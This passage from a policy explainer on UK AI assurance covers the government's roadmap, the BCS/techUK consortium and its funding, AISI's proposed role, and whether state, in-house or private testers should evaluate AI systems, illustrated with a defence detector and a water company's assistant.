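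UKAS reported in about September 2025 that seven bodies, including BSI and LRQA, were close to gaining accreditation to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Another 12 were applying. If the detector's supplier held such a certificate, the unit would know that an accredited body had found the supplier's management of AI to be orderly, but not how many patched lorries the detector finds.

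### What the roadmap had delivered by late 2026

The government and the professional body BCS launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. The technologist Emma McGuigan chairs it (Computer Weekly, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*). techUK's *One year on* (2026), a page for an event on 28 September, describes the status of each promise at that point.

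| Promise | Progress by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Consortium to build a profession | Launched in June |
| Voluntary code of ethics | Work under way |
| Skills and competencies framework | Work under way |
| Map of the information testers need | Work under way |
| £11 million innovation fund, due to open in spring 2026 | Applications apparently still to open |

The consortium's first-year tasks run to about June 2027, so its unfinished work is not yet late, but the fund is behind schedule. On 30 November Buckley described delivery of the roadmap as "well underway", but techUK helps deliver it and has an interest in reporting progress.

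There may also be little money left in the fund. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* says NPL's centre is part of the fund, not an addition to it, and NPL calls the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund. If all of NPL's £10.5 million contract comes out of the £11 million, about £500,000 remains for everyone else. A small firm hoping for a grant to develop new attacks should ask how much is available before spending weeks on an application.

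Some of the organisations that run the consortium could gain from its decisions. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* names BCS's chief executive, Sharron Gunn, as the consortium's vice chair. BCS already registers computing professionals, and its *AI ethics and professional registrations in the UK report* recommends making registration a condition of every public sector technology job, including contract jobs. That would bring BCS more members, though it might also exclude a few incompetent testers. techUK, which leads the consortium's industry group, represents companies that build, buy and test AI. These bodies have the experience to do the work, but a buyer assessing a supplier's certificate should consider who wrote the standard behind it.

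### Has the new government kept the policy?

Andy Burnham's government does not appear to have formally confirmed or dropped the roadmap. The department that wrote it no longer exists, but Kanishka Narayan, who backed the consortium as AI minister in June, is still in the job. He is also the first AI minister to attend cabinet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*). NPL's contract runs until March 2030, and the consortium has continued to meet its partners and plan its work.

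In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI, the state's own testing body, partly to test new systems and develop technical standards. Earlier that month, Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that AISI would play a significant part in shaping technical standards. Better standards could also help commercial testers, since the government gave the lack of them as a reason not to accredit firms.

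It is less clear who is now responsible for the roadmap. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) described responsibility for technology as scattered across government. The official page for Narayan's speech lists both the Cabinet Office and the business department, and either could reasonably claim the roadmap, which is meant to make AI trustworthy and help an industry grow.

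### Who should do the testing?

The advantages and drawbacks here come mainly from a study by Karner and colleagues, which compares several arrangements. The likely winners are inferred from each body's position.

| Who tests | Advantage | Drawback | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | Specialists can serve many departments | Queues, and a risk of testing models apart from the equipment they control | AISI and NPL, through bigger budgets |
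| In-house team | Knows the mission and learns from each test | Expensive to set up, and may not share what it learns | Agencies that already have experts |
| Private firms | Available now, with competing methods | Uneven quality, and the customer may not build its own skills | Testing firms and their investors |
| A mix | Firms add capacity while officials keep control | Officials may still distrust the firms | Customers with enough skill to check the work |

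The main argument against relying on a state laboratory alone is capacity. techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article on the trade body's website, says the Ministry of Defence has more than 400 AI initiatives under way. If testing each one took four specialists a month, testing them all would take 1,600 person-months, or a year's work for about 133 people. AISI has just over a hundred technical experts, according to Narayan, and they have other work. Many of the 400 may need only a light check, but systems need retesting after they change.

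The same article argues that independent evaluation is part of national sovereignty, because Britain could store its data at home and own the computers yet still depend on a supplier if nobody in the country can check what the AI does. It cites a February 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The US military faced losing an AI system it used widely, and the two sides disagreed about whether such systems were reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

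Independent tests could have narrowed the disagreement about reliability, but they would not have given the Pentagon a replacement or settled who decides how the military may use a company's product. A British tester could establish that the army unit's foreign detector misses patched lorries, but the unit would still need the supplier, or the right to retrain the model, to fix the detector. The article argues more convincingly that a buyer who cannot find a system's failures has to take the vendor's word for them. Its proposal to fund assurance as critical national infrastructure would benefit the specialist firms and public laboratories it praises.

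Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, want AISI to support the whole British assurance market. They start from the fact that AISI cannot legally compel companies to let it test their models. In September 2026, they write, the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and AISI regained access after 17 days.

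Under one proposal, AISI would set the requirements for "sovereign assurance", in which domestic firms test AI for sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure. UKAS would then certify the firms that met them, giving buyers a list to choose from. The same proposal would make Inspect, AISI's free software for evaluating AI, the standard tool for public bodies and private testers.

A list would save the water company much of the work of vetting firms. Shared software would also make results easier to compare and lower a new testing firm's costs. But if all firms used the same software in the same way, they would tend to miss the same flaws, so a second team would find less of what the first had missed. Inspect is mainly for language models, so it suits the company's assistant far better than the unit's detector.

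Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that the plan would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit, and warn against overstretching its staff. They say no other public body is better placed, although NPL already has a contract to help validate assurance products. AISI would gain a purpose that depends less on American goodwill. Approved British firms would face less foreign competition, so operators might pay more. A domestic tester would still need access to foreign models, which a British certificate cannot guarantee.

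techUK prefers to work through the existing sector regulators. Buckley reports that its paper calls on them to publish shared expectations for AI assurance, and holds that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is not the right vehicle for governing AI. That would let the energy and water regulators ask for different evidence where the dangers differ. It would also spare techUK's members a new AI law. Ministers have kept that option open. In August, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that Narayan defended voluntary testing of the most advanced models but did not rule out legislation.

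For defence, a mix of private testing and state checks looks most practical, provided the state keeps enough skill to recognise a weak tester. Dstl, which already knows how to make adversarial patches, could design one strong attack on the army unit's detector, keep it secret, and ask competing firms to match or beat it within the same limits. A firm whose best patch fell far short would not get the contract, whatever certificates it held.
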